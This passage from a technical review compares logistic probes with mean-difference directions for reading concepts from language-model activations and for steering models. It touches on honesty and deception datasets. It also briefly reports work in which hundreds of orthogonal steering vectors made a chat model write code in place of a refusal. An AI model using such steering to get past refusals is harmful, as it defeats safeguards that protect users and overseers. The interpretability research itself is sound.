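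A moderate λ avoids both extremes. Sadeghi and Becker measured λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and tried values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ. AUROC on held-out texts was highest near λ = τ, at 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for Δμ. The unit matters because τ is about 0.01 in LLaMA and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma, so λ = 1 would be about 100τ in LLaMA but less than a thousandth of τ in Gemma.

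### How the penalty turns a logistic probe

Logistic regression needs no inverse, but it suffers from the same shortage of data. If some boundary separates the training texts perfectly, lengthening w always brings the predicted probabilities closer to the labels, so no finite w is best. Researchers therefore penalise the length of w. A common version minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the total prediction loss, so a smaller C means a stronger penalty. At the minimum,

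w = C Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)hᵢ,

where yᵢ is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to the concept. If the penalty leaves out the probe's constant term, the errors in the two classes add up to the same total. The weight vector is then itself a difference between two averages, in which each text counts in proportion to the probe's error on it.

With a very strong penalty, w is so short that the probe gives every text nearly the same probability. All the texts in a class then count equally, and w points along Δμ. With a very weak penalty and separable classes, the errors shrink exponentially with distance from the boundary, so only the closest texts count. The probe drifts toward the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest possible gap between the classes. Sadeghi and Becker cite this drift as a reason not to extend their results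 on w_λ to trained probes.

Suppose the training set has four texts. The two with the concept have activations (1, 0) and (5, 4), and the two without it have (−1, 0) and (−5, −4). The mean difference is (6, 4). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 0), which depends only on the two inner texts. Since texts in the same class differ only along (1, 1), the direction of w_λ approaches (1, −1) as λ shrinks to zero. All three directions separate the four texts perfectly, yet (6, 4) and (1, −1) are 79 degrees apart.

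The strength of a penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. Multiplying every activation by 10 has the same effect on the probe's direction as multiplying C by 100. Given the values of τ above, the same setting, such as C = 1, penalises a probe on Gemma's raw activations hundreds of thousands of times less than one on LLaMA's.

Many researchers standardise the inputs first, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. This makes the penalty comparable across models, but it also changes the direction that the penalty favours. For example, if the mean difference is (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 10, the standardised mean difference is (1, 0.1), and a heavily penalised probe will point that way. Using that probe on the original activations requires dividing each weight by its standard deviation again, which gives (1, 0.01). This is 44 degrees from the original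 mean difference, even with the strongest possible penalty.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) makes this conversion before comparing the weights of two probes. The conversion leaves the scores unchanged but does not undo standardisation's effect on the fit.

The random seed can also change a probe's direction. Penalised logistic regression has a single optimum, so the seed matters only if it affects which texts are in the training set or if training stops early. Pahde and colleagues used different seeds to sample points from the same two overlapping distributions. The direction of a maximum-margin classifier changed from run to run, while the mean difference stayed close to the concept direction they had chosen.

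Language models show the same contrast. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) repeatedly splits a set of texts by topic into two halves and fits a mean difference and a probe to each half. For last-token activations on English texts, the average cosine between the two halves' mean differences was 0.86 in one model and 0.88 in another, compared with 0.52 and 0.68 for probe weights. The layer was not chosen for probe stability, so the gap might have been narrower at another layer.

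The instability arises because the inverse covariance gives the most weight to directions with the least variance, and a small error in a small variance makes a large difference to its inverse. The mean difference requires no inverse, so its errors average out as texts are added. If the classes have n₁ and n₀ texts, the expected squared length of the error in Δμ is dτ(1/n₁ + 1/n₀), where d is the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, τ = 1 and 50 texts per class, the error is about 13 long. If the true gap between the means is also 13 long, the estimate will be about 45 degrees off, compared with about 18 degrees for 500 texts per class.

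Braun measured how quickly mean differences stabilise in Llama-2-7B-Chat as the sample grows. For most of the 36 behaviours, the mean difference from 100 pairs of activations had a cosine above 0.9 with the one from all 500 pairs, and with 150 pairs the cosine was above 0.95. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which slightly inflates these figures. The mean difference is not always stable, however. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* reports that, for Yoruba texts, directions estimated from two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.11 for the mean difference and −0.02 for the probe.

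### Confounds in both estimates

More data reduces sampling error but not the error from a confound. Suppose that, in the worked example, the texts with the concept are also more formal, and formality shifts their activations by 0.5 along h₂. The mean difference becomes (2, 0.5), which is 14 degrees from the concept direction. The probe also changes, from (1, −0.8) to (1, −0.69), because h₂ now carries some information about the label as well as about the noise in h₁.

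| Shift along h₂ from the confound | Mean difference | Its angle from the concept direction | Probe direction | Its angle from the concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 0° | (1, −0.8) | −39° |
| 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | 14° | (1, −0.69) | −35° |
| 1.6 | (2, 1.6) | 39° | (1, 0) | 0° |

With a shift of 1.6, the confound's usefulness for predicting the label exactly offsets h₂'s usefulness for cancelling noise, so the probe puts zero weight on h₂ and happens to point along the true concept direction. A zero weight on h₂ therefore doesn't prove that the data are free of confounds.

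A different model, in which formality has no effect and the concept itself shifts activations by (2, 0.5), would produce the same labelled activations if the noise were the same. Δμ, Σ_W and the probe would then also be the same, so no calculation on those activations could distinguish the two models. Distinguishing them requires texts in which the concept and formality don't always occur together, such as informal texts with the concept and formal texts without it. Comparing equally formal texts with and without the concept would then give a mean difference of (2, 0) in the original model and (2, 0.5) in the other.

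Matched pairs take this further by keeping as much as possible the same on both sides. In the honesty data from *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026), each prompt gives the model a role and describes a failure it has committed, and a user then asks about the failure. The honest and dishonest versions differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The role, failure and question are therefore the same in both classes, but the classes can still differ in anything else the instruction changes in the model's reply, such as its length or how apologetic it sounds.

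Pairing helps by making every topic appear equally often in both classes, which also makes the estimate more precise. Shuffling the partners would leave Δμ unchanged, because the average difference within pairs equals the difference between the two class averages. If happiness accounts for 0.8 of the variance of 1 in each coordinate, as in the earlier example, the difference between two unrelated texts has a variance of 2. The difference between two equally happy texts has a variance of 0.4, so a fifth as many pairs give the same precision.

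Matching removes the confound from an ordinary probe too, but covariance still tilts the probe's direction because happiness varies among texts with the same label.

Researchers can also measure how much a suspected confound could contribute. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took activations from two models as they reasoned step by step on 25 tasks. They copied each activation into a prompt that asked for the answer alone, and labelled it by whether the model then answered correctly. Activations from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting how early an activation came.

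To check this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained new probes. These could learn only position, and reached an average AUROC of 0.55 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.53 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the original probes. Position therefore explains little of the original probes' success, although the test cannot rule out other uncontrolled confounds.

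### How closely the two directions agree

Herbster and colleagues compared logistic probes with mean differences at every layer of two models. For compassion, the average cosine was 0.99 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.98 in Qwen3.6-27B. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of 37 degrees.

They link the exception to weaker separation between Qwen's honest and dishonest activations. They argue that when the classes overlap more, the boundary rotates to classify more texts correctly. But under Fisher's formula, more overlap doesn't by itself rotate the boundary. Halving Δμ while keeping Σ_W fixed makes the classes overlap more, but it halves the length of Σ_W⁻¹Δμ without changing its direction.

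However, a penalised probe does respond to overlap, because it weights each text by its error on that text. When the two clouds are tight and far apart, the errors within each class are nearly equal, so the probe stays close to Δμ. When the clouds overlap, texts on the wrong side get more weight and can turn the probe away from Δμ. The explanation is therefore plausible for these probes. Another possibility is that Qwen's activations are on a larger scale, in which case the same setting, C = 1, would have penalised its probes less.

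Other studies found much lower cosines, including the 0.25 to 0.46 that Sadeghi and Becker measured. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained 150 logistic probes and converted the weights back to the original coordinates. They also computed each probe's pattern, Σw, which should point along the mean difference if the probe is good. The median cosine between the weights and the pattern was 0.30 in LLaMA and 0.23 in Qwen, while the median cosine between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 in both.

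That last figure fits the theory well, but it doesn't mean the probe weights were precise. Multiplying by Σ suppresses errors in directions with little variance, where a probe's errors tend to be largest. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The two least similar versions had a median cosine of 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen, even though any two versions shared three-quarters of their training questions. This variation is still far too small to explain cosines of 0.2 or 0.3 with the mean difference.

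Differences in the data probably explain much of the gap between these studies. Herbster and colleagues used 50 training scenarios per trait and asked the model for opposite behaviours, which tends to produce a large difference between the means. They also averaged each response's activations over all its tokens, which removed much of the variation between tokens. Mehrafarin and Konstas used thousands of single-token activations for each task, from classes that overlapped considerably. Their probes therefore had more noise to cancel and more data for learning how to cancel it.

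Regularisation probably adds to the gap. Mehrafarin and Konstas standardised the activations and chose the penalty by cross-validation, while Herbster and colleagues fixed it in advance. A probe fitted to about a hundred activations can learn little about covariance in thousands of dimensions, and a strong penalty would keep it even closer to Δμ. A cosine of 0.99 is therefore weak evidence that the true clouds are round. Since the studies also differ in their models and concepts, a proper test would refit the same probes with more texts and a range of penalties.

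### Readable without being a main axis of variation

A probe that works well on new texts proves that the concept is readable, but the concept may still account for very little of how the activations vary. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, define a stricter standard, which they call a linear world model. Let z̃ be the properties of interest, such as the positions of objects in a picture, rescaled to be uncorrelated and have variance 1. A network's activations form a linear world model of them if

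h = Wz̃ + μ + ε,

where W is a fixed matrix, μ is the mean activation, and ε is a remainder that is uncorrelated with z̃ and has at most σ² times the variance of Wz̃. If σ² is small, most of the variation in the activations comes from the chosen properties.

Their main test reverses the usual probe by predicting the activations from the properties. For a single yes-or-no concept, the best prediction is the mean of the class, so the share of variance explained is

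π(1 − π)‖Δμ‖² / tr(Σ),

where π is the share of texts with the concept and tr(Σ) is the total variance over all dimensions. This depends on the length of the mean difference and not at all on the probe. Suppose a concept separates two classes by 2 along one coordinate, with a within-class variance of only 0.01 there, and 4,095 other coordinates each have a variance of 1. A probe will read the concept almost perfectly, although it accounts for only about 0.02% of the total variance.

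Two further tests check whether the axes with the most variance are linear functions of the properties, and whether a probe trained under one condition works under another. A network can fail these tests but pass the ordinary linear readout test, because a large enough collection of random nonlinear features allows a linear readout of almost any smooth property. In a simulation with two properties, untrained networks with about 100 hidden units allowed nearly perfect readout. In wide untrained networks, however, the properties explained only about 20% of the variance in the activations.

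Training did not guarantee a linear world model either. With 1,024 hidden units, readout was perfect with or without a penalty on large weights, but the properties explained 99% of the variance with the penalty and 78% without it.

Kutluozen and colleagues then found that in DINOv3-B/16, a trained image model, a linear readout explained 88% of the variance in the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations. For an untrained copy, the figures were 33% and 2%. Choosing the readout's regularisation penalty by cross-validation raised the 33% to 66%, so the apparent benefit of training depended partly on the penalty. When they trained the readout on one drawing style and tested it on another, the correlation between its predictions and the true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65.

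In larger versions of DINOv3, the positions were easier to read but accounted for a smaller share of the variance. This makes sense because a general-purpose model has many other things to represent, and the same reasoning should apply even more strongly to a single concept in a language model. If such a concept failed the test, most of the variation around it would come from other things, which could easily turn a probe away from the mean difference. The concept could still have a direction, and Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their variance-based measures undervalue properties that are rare or have little variance.

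### One behaviour, several mean differences

Even without a probe, the same behaviour can yield several directions. Braun computed mean differences for the 36 behaviours using seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or a filled-in answer. Braun recorded the activation at the filled-in answer if there was one, and at the end of the prompt otherwise.

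The cosines between vectors from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The most similar vectors came from prompts that combined a filled-in answer with instructions, examples or both. Repeated samples of 200 to 500 training activations from the same prompt type gave vectors with cosines above 0.99, so sampling error can't explain the low values. Braun suggests that part of the difference comes from where the activations were recorded, since choosing an answer and continuing after one require different computations.

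The seven types of vector pointed in different directions, but all of them moved the model toward the intended answers, and on average they worked about equally well. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type also tended to be easy to steer with the others, with correlations above 0.8 for many pairs of types. Braun concludes that the prompts provide different linear approximations to the same behaviour, and that how well steering works depends mainly on how the model represents that behaviour.

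The seven vectors had similar average effects, but they were not interchangeable. On individual questions, the correlations between their effects were much more mixed, and some were negative. The vectors moved between 29% and 43% of questions in the wrong direction, depending on the prompt type. Braun tested every vector on the same format of multiple-choice question in one model, which may have favoured vectors trained on that format.

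## What makes an added vector steer

Whether an added vector steers the model depends on how the later layers process the change. Class means and covariances describe activations before anyone adds a vector, so they can't explain why vectors as different as Braun's all steered the model.

It therefore makes sense to define a steering direction by its effect. We measure the behaviour with a number m, such as the log-odds that the next word is "yes" rather than "no". A vector v steers at an activation h if m rises as the strength α increases from zero. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) defines steering this way for models that control robots. It requires that the expected value of some physical quantity, such as the position of an object, never fall as α grows. The vector can depend on the robot's current state, because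 the same change in action has different results in different states.

### The gradient through the later layers

For a small push,

m(h + αv) ≈ m(h) + α g·v,

where g is the gradient of m at h. Each entry of g is the rate at which m changes when the matching entry of h changes. Researchers compute it by backpropagation, the procedure that training uses to trace an output back through the layers.

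For a given prompt and activation h, g depends only on the later layers. Changing the labelled dataset therefore changes Δμ and Σ_W, which are averages over its texts, but not g. Because training shapes both a model's activations and the layers that use them, g may well line up with Δμ in practice, but the formulas don't require it to.

In the worked example, Δμ is (2, 0) and the probe points along (1, −0.8). The table shows how much a step of length 1 along each direction changes m, for three possible sets of later layers.

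| Gradient g | Step along Δμ | Step along the probe |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.78 |
| (1, −0.8) | 1 | 1.28 |
| (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | −0.23 |

Δμ steers better if the later layers use only the first coordinate, while the probe direction steers better if they use the same combination as the probe. In the last row, adding the probe direction pushes the behaviour the wrong way. The labelled activations are the same in all three cases, so the AUROC stays at 0.92 along Δμ and 0.99 along the probe direction.

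The gradient has a useful form when m is the total probability P of a set of tokens that express the concept, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Adding v changes each token's logit, the score that the softmax function turns into a probability. Let ℓᵢ be the change in token i's logit. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average:

Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄),

where ℓ̄ is the mean of the changes, weighted by the current probabilities. Summing this over the concept's tokens gives the covariance between ℓ and an indicator that is 1 for those tokens and 0 for all others. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

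g·v = σ(ℓ) × √(P(1 − P)) × corr(ℓ, indicator).

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (Shafran and Geva, 2026) is named after these factors. Capacity, σ(ℓ), measures how much the push changes the output. Responsiveness, √(P(1 − P)), is small when the concept's tokens are very unlikely or already almost certain. Alignment is the correlation, which is negative if the push favours other tokens. Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could reverse it.

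In Shafran and Geva's models, sensitivity to a push was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, about 1% of the dimensions. Mean differences had 26% more capacity than probe directions of the same length, and both had more than random directions. When they trained probes using only the sensitive directions, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and detection accuracy fell by only 3%.

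The sensitive directions also changed with the context. A fixed vector v therefore has an average effect of α ḡ·v, where ḡ is the gradient averaged over contexts. For example, if two questions have gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2), adding (1, 1) raises m by 3 on the first and lowers it by 1 on the second, for an average gain of 1. This would explain how Braun's vectors could work on average but have the opposite of the intended effect on many individual questions.

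### A budget for side effects

Comparing vectors of equal length is somewhat arbitrary, because someone who steers a model cares less about the vector's length than about what else it changes. A common measure of that change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after the vector is added, which is zero when the predictions are identical and positive otherwise.

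Since the divergence is at its minimum when α = 0, its slope there is zero. The first term that matters is therefore quadratic:

side effect ≈ ½α² vᵀFv,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the predictions are to a push in each direction. For vectors added just before the output step, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, show that vᵀFv is the variance of the logit changes under the current prediction. A push that raises every logit equally costs nothing, because softmax ignores it. At earlier layers, vᵀFv is approximately the same variance, with the logit changes calculated through the layers in between. Shafran and Geva tested the formula with 64 random directions and strengths from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted divergence closely followed the observed one.

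To find the best direction, fix the desired gain at g·δ = ρ, where δ = αv is the whole push, and minimise ½δᵀFδ. At the minimum, the gradient of the cost must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so Fδ = νg for some number ν. Solving this gives

δ = νF⁻¹g, with ν = ρ / (gᵀF⁻¹g).

The best direction is therefore F⁻¹g, and its side effect is ρ²/(2gᵀF⁻¹g). Doubling the desired gain quadruples the side effect.

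The same algebra gave Fisher's discriminant, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. Both formulas maximise a linear gain relative to a quadratic penalty, but Σ_W measures how activations vary between texts, while F measures how the model's output responds to an added vector. The two matrices need not be similar. Suppose g is (1, 0) and F has 1s on its diagonal. The table gives the side effect of raising m by 1 for two values of F's off-diagonal entries.

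| Push | Off-diagonal 0.8 | Off-diagonal −0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), along Δμ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (1, −0.8), along the probe | 0.18 | 1.46 |
| (1, 0.8) | 1.46 | 0.18 |

At 0.8, F happens to equal Σ_W and the probe is the best direction to add, but at −0.8 the probe has about eight times the side effect of the best direction.

Capacity is the square root of vᵀFv, so if the side effect being limited is the total change in the same prediction, a direction with half the capacity can take twice the α for the same side effect. Under that limit, only alignment makes one direction steer better than another. The 26% higher capacity of mean differences may therefore mean only that they need a smaller α.

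The total change includes the intended one, but *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that F⁻¹g also minimises the change among unrelated tokens under a condition called separability. Separability holds exactly when every pair of tokens that expresses the concept, such as "run" and "runs", has the same log-odds. In practice F is close to singular, so the authors add a small multiple of the identity to F before inverting it.

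They compared this direction with g itself by replacing F with the identity matrix in the same procedure. They steered toward one of three verb endings and recomputed the direction after each step. When both versions changed the verb equally, g disturbed unrelated tokens more, by a median factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. In the deepest layers tested in the two larger models, the difference was not significant. Changing a verb ending affects a single predictable word, so the advantage may differ for a trait such as honesty, which affects a whole reply.

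### Why many directions can steer

If only the first-order effect on m matters, every vector v with the same g·v works equally well. In a d-dimensional space, these vectors form a (d − 1)-dimensional plane. In the worked example with g = (1, 0), the vectors (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, −5) all raise m by 1.

Requiring more of the output to match narrows the choice of push only slightly. *Activation Flow* (2026) constructs pushes that change a chosen set of logits by prescribed amounts. If the activation has d dimensions and n logits are chosen, the push can still vary along d − n dimensions without changing those logits to first order. With 4,096 dimensions and 20 logits, 4,076 would remain.

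Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the same argument for all the logits at once and conclude that behaviour alone can't identify a steering vector. Their experimental evidence is weaker. They added random vectors of length 1, orthogonal to the steering vector, and found little change in the scores for traits such as politeness. But a random vector that short would probably have little effect in a space with thousands of dimensions, even if its direction could affect the model's output. They also found that two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 had similar effects, which could mean that neither vector did much.

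Only a limited number of orthogonal vectors can steer efficiently, because their squared cosines with g can't add up to more than 1. If each cosine is at least c, there can be at most 1/c² vectors, or 11 for c = 0.3. If the vectors are only nearly orthogonal, with cosines of up to ε between them, the limit is (1 − ε)/(c² − ε), or 12 for c = 0.3 and ε = 0.01.

Nadaf cites more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all made a small chat model write code. If a single gradient explained their effect, and they were exactly orthogonal, they couldn't all have a cosine above 0.035 with that gradient. They would need to be long to make up for this, and they had a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original vector. Those cut back to 7 no longer worked. An original of length 7 with a cosine of 0.1 would have the same first-order effect as a vector of length 20 with a cosine of 0.035.

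However, the average of 20 such vectors, which is only about 4.5 long, produced an ordinary refusal, and lengthening it restored the code. Averaging should preserve g·v, because each vector contributes about the same amount, so the average should have made the model write code without being lengthened. The model evidently responded to these vectors nonlinearly. The search also favoured this outcome, because it trained every new vector, added at layer 8, to reproduce the original's activations at layer 16, and different vectors added at one layer can produce nearly the same activations a few layers later.

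### Where the first-order picture fails

The gradient g describes only the response to a very small push. In some models, the output barely changes until the push reaches a certain size, and then changes quickly. Below that size, g is close to zero, so it gives little indication of what a larger push would do.

At the other extreme, the response saturates. Suppose a push raises the log-odds of a word by 2. If the word's probability was 50%, the gradient predicts a rise to 100%, but the true value is 88%. If it was 1%, the gradient predicts 3%, but the true value is 7%. Shafran and Geva found that steering rarely promotes words the context makes very unlikely. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already in the top 2.5% of the vocabulary.

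The estimate of side effects, ½α² vᵀFv, is also local. Entesari and colleagues point out that the true divergence can be larger or smaller, so keeping the estimate within the budget doesn't guarantee that the true divergence is within it.

Curved representations cause a different problem. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, the direction from one day to the next changes around the circle. On a circle of radius 1, a step of length 1 along the tangent at (1, 0) ends at (1, 1), which is 41% too far from the centre. The later layers may never have received such an activation in training. Wang and colleagues partly avoid this by taking several smaller steps and recomputing the direction after each one. Other researchers fit a curved surface to the activations and steer along it.

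### Reading a concept without controlling it

A direction can detect a concept well and still have g·v close to zero for the behaviour of interest. One possible reason is that the model uses the concept for something else. For example, a model may represent how formal a text is because this helps it predict vocabulary. If the user asks it to add two numbers, a probe can still detect the formality of the request, but formality doesn't affect the answer.

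The model may also use the signal at a different layer from the one where the vector is added. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a signal written at layer 8 and used at layer 12 can still be readable at layer 20, but a vector added at layer 20 comes too late to affect layer 12.

Finally, the model may store the signal redundantly. Suppose two coordinates carry the concept and the later layers respond only when both are high. A probe can then read the concept from either coordinate, but raising only one does not make the later layers respond.

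Three studies from 2026 tried to control behaviour with directions that detected something relevant to it. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, studied two aspects of empathy in written replies: showing understanding of a person's situation, and responding to it with warmth. For each aspect, Jisun computed a mean-difference direction from 100 strong and 100 weak examples in each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All six directions separated new examples well, with gaps between classes of 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations.

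Jisun then added the directions while the models replied to 50 prompts, 40 of them emotional. A classifier scored the replies for warmth from 0 to 2, and the warmth direction raised the score by 0.29 in Qwen, 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma. These gains were 26%, 8% and 4% of the natural gap between replies to emotional and neutral prompts. So the direction gave some control, at least over the classifier's score. Jisun also had six people rate the replies, but they failed a calibration test, so we can't tell from their ratings whether readers would notice a difference.

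Adding the understanding direction changed the text considerably, but the understanding scores barely changed. Jisun doesn't count this as evidence that steering had no effect on understanding, because the classifier also failed to separate 16 pairs of replies written to differ in understanding but not in warmth. If steering had produced a difference of that size, the classifier would probably have missed it.

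Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested the finding from behavioural economics that people tend to take more risk after a loss on paper than after a settled one. They computed the mean difference between settled and unsettled outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B, using 756 prompt pairs. This direction separated the two kinds of outcome on new prompts, including some written by another model.

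They added this direction at several strengths to 648 prompts that asked the model for a wager of 1 to 1,000 francs and a risk preference from 1 to 5. About three-quarters of the replies were usable. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs, but the median change was zero at every strength. Pushing toward "unsettled" at strength 50 raised the average by 12 francs, and pushing toward "settled" at the same strength raised it by 7. If g·v had been consistently nonzero, opposite pushes would have had opposite effects.

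The direction did slightly influence the model's answers when Walsh and Barkett asked it to classify the outcomes. The share of "settled" answers rose from 14% to 20% when they added the direction and fell to 12% when they subtracted it. Some of those prompts contained the instruction twice, so this is only a rough check. Still, the result fits the idea that a direction can affect one behaviour and not another, since each behaviour has its own gradient.

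The third study, Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), uses a looped model, which runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin trained a probe on the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning about logic puzzles. The probe predicted, with an AUROC of 0.76, whether the final answer would be correct. It scored a correct answer higher than an incorrect answer to the same question 74% of the time.

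Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction to improve the answers:

- the weight vector of a probe
- the same vector, rescaled to match the size of the activations
- the gradient of a probe's score
- the difference between the mean activations of successful and unsuccessful answers
- a small trained network derived from a classifier
- a network trained to raise the logit of the correct answer
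- a network trained by reinforcement learning to earn a reward for the whole answer

None of the probe directions consistently improved success on new questions, although they changed the output. The reinforcement-learning version raised its reward during training but did no better than a random direction of the same size on 12 new tasks. The tests were small, and the directions came from earlier probes, not the one that read the first 48 tokens.

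Correctness may be an especially hard target for a fixed vector. Making an answer correct means promoting "true" on one question and "false" on another, so the gradients for different questions can cancel out. The probe may also have learned to detect something that accompanies errors. On one set of questions, its success at telling right from wrong answers to the same question came mostly from pairs in which the wrong answer came sooner, and a classifier given only the text did about as well. Pushing the activations away from signs of haste would not necessarily supply the missing reasoning.

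### Addition and ablation

Adding a vector tests whether more of something is enough to change behaviour. Ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on what is already there. For a vector v of length 1, ablation adds −(v·h)v, so its first-order effect on m is

−(v·h)(g·v).

This is zero if g·v is zero or if h has no component along v. A vector can therefore steer strongly even though the model never uses that direction by itself.

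Redundancy can also make the two tests disagree. Suppose two coordinates each carry a copy of the concept. If the later layers respond to whichever copy is larger, raising one changes the behaviour but removing one does not. If they respond to whichever is smaller, the results are reversed.

Jisun's results for Gemma look like the second case. Adding the understanding direction had no measurable effect, but projecting it out lowered the classifier's understanding score from 0.31 to 0.11. Replies also shrank from 100 to 66 words, but most of the drop in score remained after correcting for length. The two tests aren't directly comparable, however, because Jisun added the vector at one layer and removed it at all of them.

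A small, informal test from June 2026 compared adding directions with projecting them out in four model families, using mean differences and logistic probes for refusal and sycophancy. Adding the directions changed the behaviour steadily as the strength increased, but projecting them out gave mixed results. In Llama-3, projecting out the mean difference reduced sycophancy, but projecting out the probe direction did not. In Gemma-2, projecting out the probe direction reduced refusals, while projecting out the mean difference raised them by 3 percentage points.

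A confound in the mean difference may explain the Gemma result. Removing the largest axis of variation within the classes before recomputing the mean difference turned the 3-point rise into a 17-point fall. Alternatively, zero may have been the wrong target, because ablation sets the component along v to zero rather than to its average in texts without the concept. If the component averages −1 in texts with the concept and −3 in texts without it, ablation moves both groups toward more of the concept. The test can show that addition and ablation may disagree, but it covered too few models and behaviours to show how often they do.

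### What a null result leaves open

Steering may fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer. In Jisun's experiment, adding the warmth direction raised Llama's score at layer 10 but not at layer 5. Jisun chose layer 5 because the direction still separated the examples well there after a correction for surface wording. Walsh and Barkett steered at a single layer, so their result does not show whether the same information affects wagers at other layers.

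The push may also have been too weak. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a direction that perfectly separated true statements from false ones. The paper tested adding it to a model that gave false answers in prompts about a rival. At strengths of up to 8.6% of the activation's typical length, the model answered truthfully in 0 of 1,000 trials. This rules out a sizeable effect at those strengths, but not at higher ones. Weakness is a poor explanation for Jisun's result in Gemma. When the warmth score barely moved, Jisun tripled the push. The text changed more, but the score never rose by more than 0.04.

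Later layers may also compensate for the change. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer, another often made up for part of the loss. Some compensation comes from normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard size. If ablation shrinks the activation, normalisation enlarges what remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling can make up for around 30% of an ablated attention head's direct effect, on average across many layers.

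Those experiments removed whole components, so the figures may not apply to a single direction. The gradient is computed through all the later layers, so it already includes any compensation they make for small pushes. If they cancel a small push completely, g·v is zero and the vector is not a working control at that layer. Because later layers can repair the change, an ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the model ignores the information.

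A null result is more informative if another vector, added at the same layer and with a similar side effect, does change the behaviour. Kirin confirmed that the added vectors reached the output, but had no vector known to improve the answers. The seven failures therefore don't show whether the directions were poor or whether no fixed vector added at that layer would have helped.

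## Experiments that steer with both probes and mean differences

In each of two papers from 2023, steering language models with the mean difference usually worked better than steering them with a logistic probe's weights. Two studies from 2026 repeated the comparison with more controls and more behaviours.

### The 2023 comparisons

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered LLaMA-7B by changing the outputs of its attention heads, which move information between tokens. They trained a probe on each head's output to tell true answers to TruthfulQA questions from false ones, then added a vector, ασθ, only to the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes. Here θ is a direction of length 1, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α is a strength they tuned separately for each type of direction.

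The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model could avoid every falsehood by declining to comment. The score was 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with probe weights and 42.3% with mean differences.

The mean differences also disturbed the model more, changing its next-token predictions on ordinary web text by a KL divergence of 0.27, compared with 0.06 for the probe weights. Because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the strength, pushing 2.1 times as hard along the probe weights would raise their divergence to 0.27. Their gain would rise from 4.3 points to about 9, compared with 11.8 for the mean differences. This estimate probably overstates the probe's gain, since Li and colleagues searched over strengths and found that the model tolerated strong pushes better along the mean difference.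 Still, much of the gap in gains could come from the size of the push.

Measuring the push in standard deviations contributes to this, because activations usually vary more along the mean difference. In the worked example, the standard deviation over all texts is 1.41 along Δμ and 0.91 along the probe direction, so the same α produces a 55% longer push along Δμ.

Marks and Tegmark steered the residual stream of two LLaMA-2 models. They first swapped activations between prompts containing true and false statements, and found that the activations at the end of a statement strongly affected whether the model labelled it true. They then shifted these activations along directions computed from other statements, such as claims about cities. Each test prompt gave two labelled statements about Spanish words and a third for the model to label. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect. A score of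 1 means the model labelled false statements "true" as confidently as it normally did true ones, or labelled true statements "false" as confidently as it normally did false ones.

The table averages their results over the four sets of true and false statements that supplied the directions.

| | Probe, 13B model | Mean difference, 13B model | Probe, 70B model | Mean difference, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
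| Making false statements pass as true | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Making true statements pass as false | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The mean difference works much better than the probe in the smaller model. In the larger model, it works slightly better when steering in one direction and no better when steering in the other.

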